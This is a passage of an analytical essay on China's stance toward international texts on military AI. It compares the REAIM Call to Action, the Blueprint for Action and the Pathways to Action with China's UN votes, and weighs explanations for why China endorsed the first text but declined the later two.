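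In their reply, they excuse the gap without denying it and cite no published Chinese procedure. China's 2021 position paper sets out principles but not how the PLA tests or approves a system. Lack of experience only partly excuses the gap. By early 2023 Britain and France had adopted national policies on military AI, and all 30 NATO members had agreed on common principles, as Just Security noted. Many of those countries had far smaller AI industries than China.

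A year later Stokes, a researcher at CNAS, told an American commission on competition with China that Beijing provided "little transparency" about its military modernisation, including AI. He found little public evidence of specific AI systems in service with the PLA, and called China's policy on regulating autonomous weapons ambiguous. He was candid about how little outsiders know, though his audience expected a focus on Chinese threats.

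The American declaration would not have solved this problem even if China had joined. Under its transparency measure, a state's own defence personnel should be able to audit the data and methods behind a system, but Steene and Jenks stress that the measure gives no such access to anyone outside that state's defence establishment. Endorsers also decide for themselves which information is "appropriate" to release, so China could have endorsed the declaration and kept almost everything secret.

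### What evidence would settle the disagreements?

Marijan thought China accepts agreements only on its own terms, whereas Zhu and Su thought Western countries set the terms. The Call to Action does not support either claim well, because it lacks both China's main demands and most of the detailed practices in the American declaration. Successive drafts, with the changes each delegation requested, would show what each one conceded. They would also test Javadi and Onderco's inference about the missing reference to the American declaration.

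Javadi and Onderco disagree with Human Rights Watch partly about values. Documents can't settle whether a weak text that includes China and the United States is better than a strong one without them. But the two sides also make different predictions. Javadi and Onderco hoped that inclusive dialogue would prepare the ground for a binding convention, while Human Rights Watch feared that voluntary texts would replace one. Javadi and Onderco's view would be more plausible if endorsers of the Call to Action later supported binding rules and cited REAIM as a reason.

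Only China could provide evidence that the endorsement changed its behaviour, for example by publishing a national framework for military AI or new PLA rules on testing. Without such documents, outsiders can't easily tell whether China ignored its promise or kept it in secret.

China's choices in 2023 also leave its main objection to the American declaration unclear. It supported a vague text from the Netherlands and South Korea but not a detailed one from the United States, so it could have objected to either the detail or the American authorship. South Korea produced a more detailed text in 2024, and China's response to it could help separate the two explanations.

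## Why did China not endorse the texts of 2024 and 2026?

China declined to endorse the Blueprint for Action, which South Korea offered the second REAIM summit in September 2024. The Blueprint was more detailed than the Call to Action and did not come from Washington. Taken alone, China's refusal suggests that Beijing had stayed out of the American Political Declaration because of its detail rather than its authorship. But the Blueprint also mentions the American declaration by name and has a clause on nuclear weapons, and either could have put China off. The Pathways to Action, which came out of the A Coruña summit in February 2026, contains neither, but China did not endorse it.

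### How the Blueprint differs from the Call to Action

*Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that 61 states supported the Blueprint. Many countries besides China did not, and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit* counts 30 that attended without endorsing it. Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* that government representatives called the new text more "action-oriented" than the one from The Hague.

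On the most relevant subjects, the three summit texts compare like this:

| Subject | Call to Action (2023) | Blueprint for Action (2024) | Pathways to Action (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Endorsers "will work to ensure" that humans remain responsible; oversight is important | Responsibility can never pass to machines; humans stay appropriately involved, including in the use of force | States and individuals remain accountable; decision-support software should not replace human judgement |
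| Nuclear weapons | No mention | Human control of all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use | No mention |
| Weapons of mass destruction | No mention | AI must not contribute to their spread | No mention |
| Risk assessment | Endorsers recognise the need for it | A list of risks, and further talks on testing, legal review and risk reduction | States should consider assessments before deployment and update them |
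| American Political Declaration | No mention | Acknowledged | No mention |

China is very unlikely to have objected to the Blueprint's wording on human control, even though it is firmer than the 2023 wording. China's own 2021 position paper called for human control of "relevant weapon systems", whereas the Blueprint refers only to "appropriate" human involvement (REAIM, 2024).

Risk assessment is equally unlikely to have been the obstacle. The Blueprint names an arms race, miscalculation and escalation among the dangers of military AI, and its endorsers commit to discussing measures such as testing protocols further. Ma Shengkun, a deputy head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, led China's delegation. According to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), he similarly urged all countries to strengthen risk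 assessment and personnel training, avoid miscalculation and prevent an arms race.

China officially shares the aim of the clause on weapons of mass destruction, as a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Blueprint's next point is more awkward for China, because a Chinese diplomat could read it as support for the American export controls on chips. It calls for "robust control and security measures" to keep harmful military AI from "irresponsible actors", without specifying who those are. But the Blueprint also says that such measures should not undermine fair access to AI for non-military purposes, which is close to what China's ambassador Tan Jian had asked for in The Hague.

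In other respects the Blueprint was closer to Tan's speech than the Call to Action was. It supports the full participation of developing countries in discussions on governing military AI, whereas the 2023 text mainly called for them to share in the benefits. It also names several UN bodies and a General Assembly resolution. China's unmet demands alone therefore do not easily explain why it endorsed the Call to Action but not the Blueprint.

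### The nuclear clause

The Blueprint bans nothing, and its nuclear clause is only part of one of its 20 points. AFP's headline, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), made that clause look like the whole agreement and made it look as if China had refused the clause itself.

China also accepted a version of the principle two months later, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's account, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This rules out the explanation that Beijing declined to endorse the 2024 text because it wanted the option of letting software launch its nuclear missiles.

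However, the Lima statement is narrower than the Blueprint. The two presidents spoke only of the decision itself, while the Blueprint covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions, which could include analysing early-warning data or relaying orders. China may have been willing to say that a human decides, but unwilling to accept a rule about the systems used to inform the decision.

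A later vote fits this reading. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines that affirm this control. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by RSIS, a research school in Singapore, notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained. China abstained, as RSIS reported in an earlier commentary.

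The vote is only weak evidence of why China did not endorse the Blueprint in Seoul. The United States voted against resolution 80/23 although it had endorsed the Blueprint's nuclear clause the year before, under a different president. A government can also object to a resolution's demands about published doctrine while accepting the principle behind it.

### What China said about its refusal

Chinese officials gave no public reason in Seoul or afterwards. The day after the summit, a reporter from the Chinese broadcaster Dragon TV asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning for more details about it. She replied that the delegation had presented China's principles, which other parties "well recognized", and that China would remain "open and constructive". The ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024) includes this exchange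 but no question about the refusal. Fox News pointed out that she did not explain it. Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, complained that foreign media had "hyped" the matter, but did not explain the refusal either.

### The A Coruña summit

The Pathways to Action asks considerably more of governments than the earlier texts did. In the document that REAIM issued, states are to conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, keep audit trails, set up ways to report incidents, and test systems for defined uses. It encourages each state to designate a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer. Its voluntary confidence-building measures include sharing information on legal reviews and exploring visits to one another's facilities, where national security permits. Some of the wording is still soft. For instance, states need only "consider" risk assessments.

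Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, described the document as 20 principles. It has 28 numbered points, but the first seven are introductory and the last addresses future hosts, which probably explains the difference. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 had endorsed it by the close of the summit, and RSIS counted 40 endorsements by 26 February. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs later listed 45 endorsing countries, which did not include China or the United States.

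Li Chijiang, another deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese delegation. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* gives the ministry's account of his remarks in English. The account centres on "human-centered military artificial intelligence". Li asked states to give up "the obsession with absolute military advantage", comply with international humanitarian law, and keep relevant weapon systems under human control at all times. He wanted rules that treat applications according to their risk and rest on broad consensus, with the UN playing "its due role".

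Li also said that China would advance "military intelligentization", the Chinese armed forces' term for building AI into their equipment and operations, but would not enter an AI arms race and would "maintain policy transparency". He did not say why China was declining a text that offered several ways to show such transparency. His wording on human control was stricter than that of the Pathways, which doesn't use the phrase "human control".

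The fullest Chinese explanation comes from a journalist. Jin Liang of Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the city's Communist Party committee, wrote a commentary that Geopolitechs summarises. It is not an official account of the government's reasons, although Jin often writes as if describing what "China believes". According to Jin:

- principles such as "responsible use" are too vague, and nothing in the text offsets the lead of states that developed the technology early;
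- the framework could entrench Western dominance and limit the technological independence of developing countries;
- China is catching up quickly in military AI and needs room to develop and deploy its own systems;
- verification is so difficult that any state which restrains itself risks helping a rival that doesn't.

Jin's worry about losing room for development is a more plausible reason than the complaint about vagueness. A state that endorses the Pathways but keeps no audit trails can be criticized for it, a risk that endorsers of the Call to Action did not face. Vagueness cannot explain the change since 2023, because the Call to Action was vaguer and China endorsed it. The complaint also conflicts with Jin's worry, since a text too vague to matter would hardly restrict anyone.

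Jin says the United States refused because it wanted to keep its technological lead and leave room for "gray-zone" operations, yet he treats the same desire for flexibility as reasonable in China's case.

### China's votes at the United Nations

China's record at the UN during these years divides by subject:

| Year | Resolution | Subject | China's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78/241 | Autonomous weapons | Abstained |
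| 2024 | 79/62 | Autonomous weapons | Abstained |
| 2024 | 79/239 | AI in the military domain | In favour |
| 2025 | 80/57 | Autonomous weapons | Abstained |
| 2025 | 80/58 | AI in the military domain | Probably in favour |
| 2025 | 80/23 | AI in nuclear command and control | Abstained |

Branka Marijan had cited the 2023 abstention in her criticism of China. Human Rights Watch (2024) lists China among 15 states that abstained in 2024, alongside India, Israel and Ukraine. The 2025 resolution urged members of the CCW to finish their work on elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations" (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). China abstained again. In October 2025, its diplomats had told the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that the CCW was the most suitable forum for autonomous weapons and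 that a binding instrument could follow when conditions were ripe (China's UN delegation, *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*).

China has been more supportive on military AI in general. The roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) shows that China and the United States voted in favour and Russia voted against. The United Nations summary of the 2025 resolution lists the five states that opposed it and the five that abstained. China is not among them, so it either voted in favour or did not vote. It probably voted in favour, given its vote in 2024 and its part in the talks that followed.

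The United States moved the other way, changing its vote from "yes" in 2024 to "no" in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The U.S. delegation to the UN explained that the Trump administration would reject any attempt by the UN to assert control over AI.

Resolution 80/58 set up a three-day exchange of views in Geneva. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, governments were to discuss existing and emerging proposals for norms, and next steps. Ambassador Shen Jian spoke there on 15 June 2026. According to Fudan University's summary, he called the military use of AI an "irreversible trend" and wanted all relevant weapon systems under human control at all times. He also asked for a consensus-based framework that includes all countries. The summary mentions no new proposal or offer to publish Chinese rules or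 procedures.

It is unclear what China told the First Committee about military AI in autumn 2026. A year earlier, in a statement published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Shen had presented the usual principles of prudence, human-centred AI and multilateralism, and defended every country's right to peaceful uses of technology. China also pursued the issue of peaceful uses in 2026. On 4 December CGTN reported that the Assembly had again passed China's resolution on the subject by a large majority, and that the foreign ministry had called technological barriers contrary to public sentiment. Tan had made the same complaint in The Hague.

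### Did worse relations with the United States and its allies cause the change?

There was plenty of hostility by the time of the A Coruña summit. In November 2025 an American diplomat accused China of the largest nuclear build-up since the end of the Cold War, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Less than three weeks after the summit, Ambassador Shen Jian deplored the rise of "the law of the jungle and unilateralism" in *Remarks by H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian at the High-Level Segment* (2026).

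A general decline in relations with the United States does not explain why China endorsed the Call to Action in 2023 but refused to endorse the Seoul text in September 2024. Relations were also very bad when China endorsed the Call to Action. Twelve days earlier, an American fighter had shot down a Chinese balloon off the coast of South Carolina, and the US secretary of state had already postponed a visit to Beijing. By September 2024, the two governments were talking more than they had been at the time of the Hague summit.

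Hostility to American allies also does not explain why China declined to endorse the two texts. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored both UN resolutions on military AI, as RSIS points out. China voted for the first in December 2024, three months after declining to endorse the Blueprint in Seoul.

The American refusal in 2026 makes this explanation even weaker. China could have endorsed the Pathways and presented itself as the more responsible power with little diplomatic downside, but it did not. Attendees told Waldersee that tension between Washington and Europe made some countries hesitate, but these were governments worried about their ties with the United States. Rivalry may still have made some clauses in the Blueprint harder for China to accept, especially the reference to the American declaration.

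### Does China simply prefer the UN?

China said in 2023 that the UN should be the main channel, and from late 2024 the UN had its own process on military AI. Beijing supported that process but declined the REAIM texts, which is consistent with wanting to move the subject from REAIM to the UN. RSIS calls it misleading to blame the UN process for divisions at A Coruña, because REAIM's founders created that process to complement REAIM. But China could still treat it as a substitute, whatever its sponsors intended.

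China's preference for the UN can't explain the change by itself, because it was just as strong in February 2023, when China endorsed a text that didn't mention the organisation. The new UN process came too late to explain the decision in Seoul, because the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI more than three months after the summit. The Pathways takes note of both UN resolutions and describes REAIM as complementing parallel initiatives, so a state that supported the UN process could endorse it without contradiction, as dozens did.

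China seems to prefer forums that decide by consensus, rather than UN forums in general, since it abstained in UN votes three times on autonomous weapons and once on nuclear command systems. The CCW decides by consensus, whereas a majority can adopt a General Assembly resolution over China's objections and a summit host can publish a text without China's name. Shen's request in Geneva for a consensus-based framework suggests the same preference. It also helps explain why China could accept the elements on autonomous weapons that CCW experts agreed on in September 2026, since China had been able to shape or block them.

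### Were the later texts too specific?

The greater specificity of the Pathways is the best explanation on the public record for why China did not endorse them at A Coruña. The more obvious political objections no longer applied, because the Pathways did not come from Washington, omitted nuclear weapons and did not mention the American declaration. But they listed practices that outsiders could ask about. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. She did not name China, but the description fits a government that has published little about its armed forces' procedures.

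China's UN votes mostly follow the same pattern. It supported resolutions that kept discussion going and abstained on texts that pressed for negotiations or made demands about nuclear systems.

China's decision in Seoul is harder to explain this way. Most points in the Blueprint still "affirm", "recognize" or "stress" something, and its most technical passage commits endorsers only to discuss testing and verification. Another point says that work on responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation. If China rejected the Blueprint for being too specific, it probably objected to a few clauses rather than to the overall level of detail. The most likely ones are the broad nuclear clause, the reference to "irresponsible actors" and the mention of the American declaration, but no published draft or Chinese statement shows which mattered, or whether China asked the hosts to change any.
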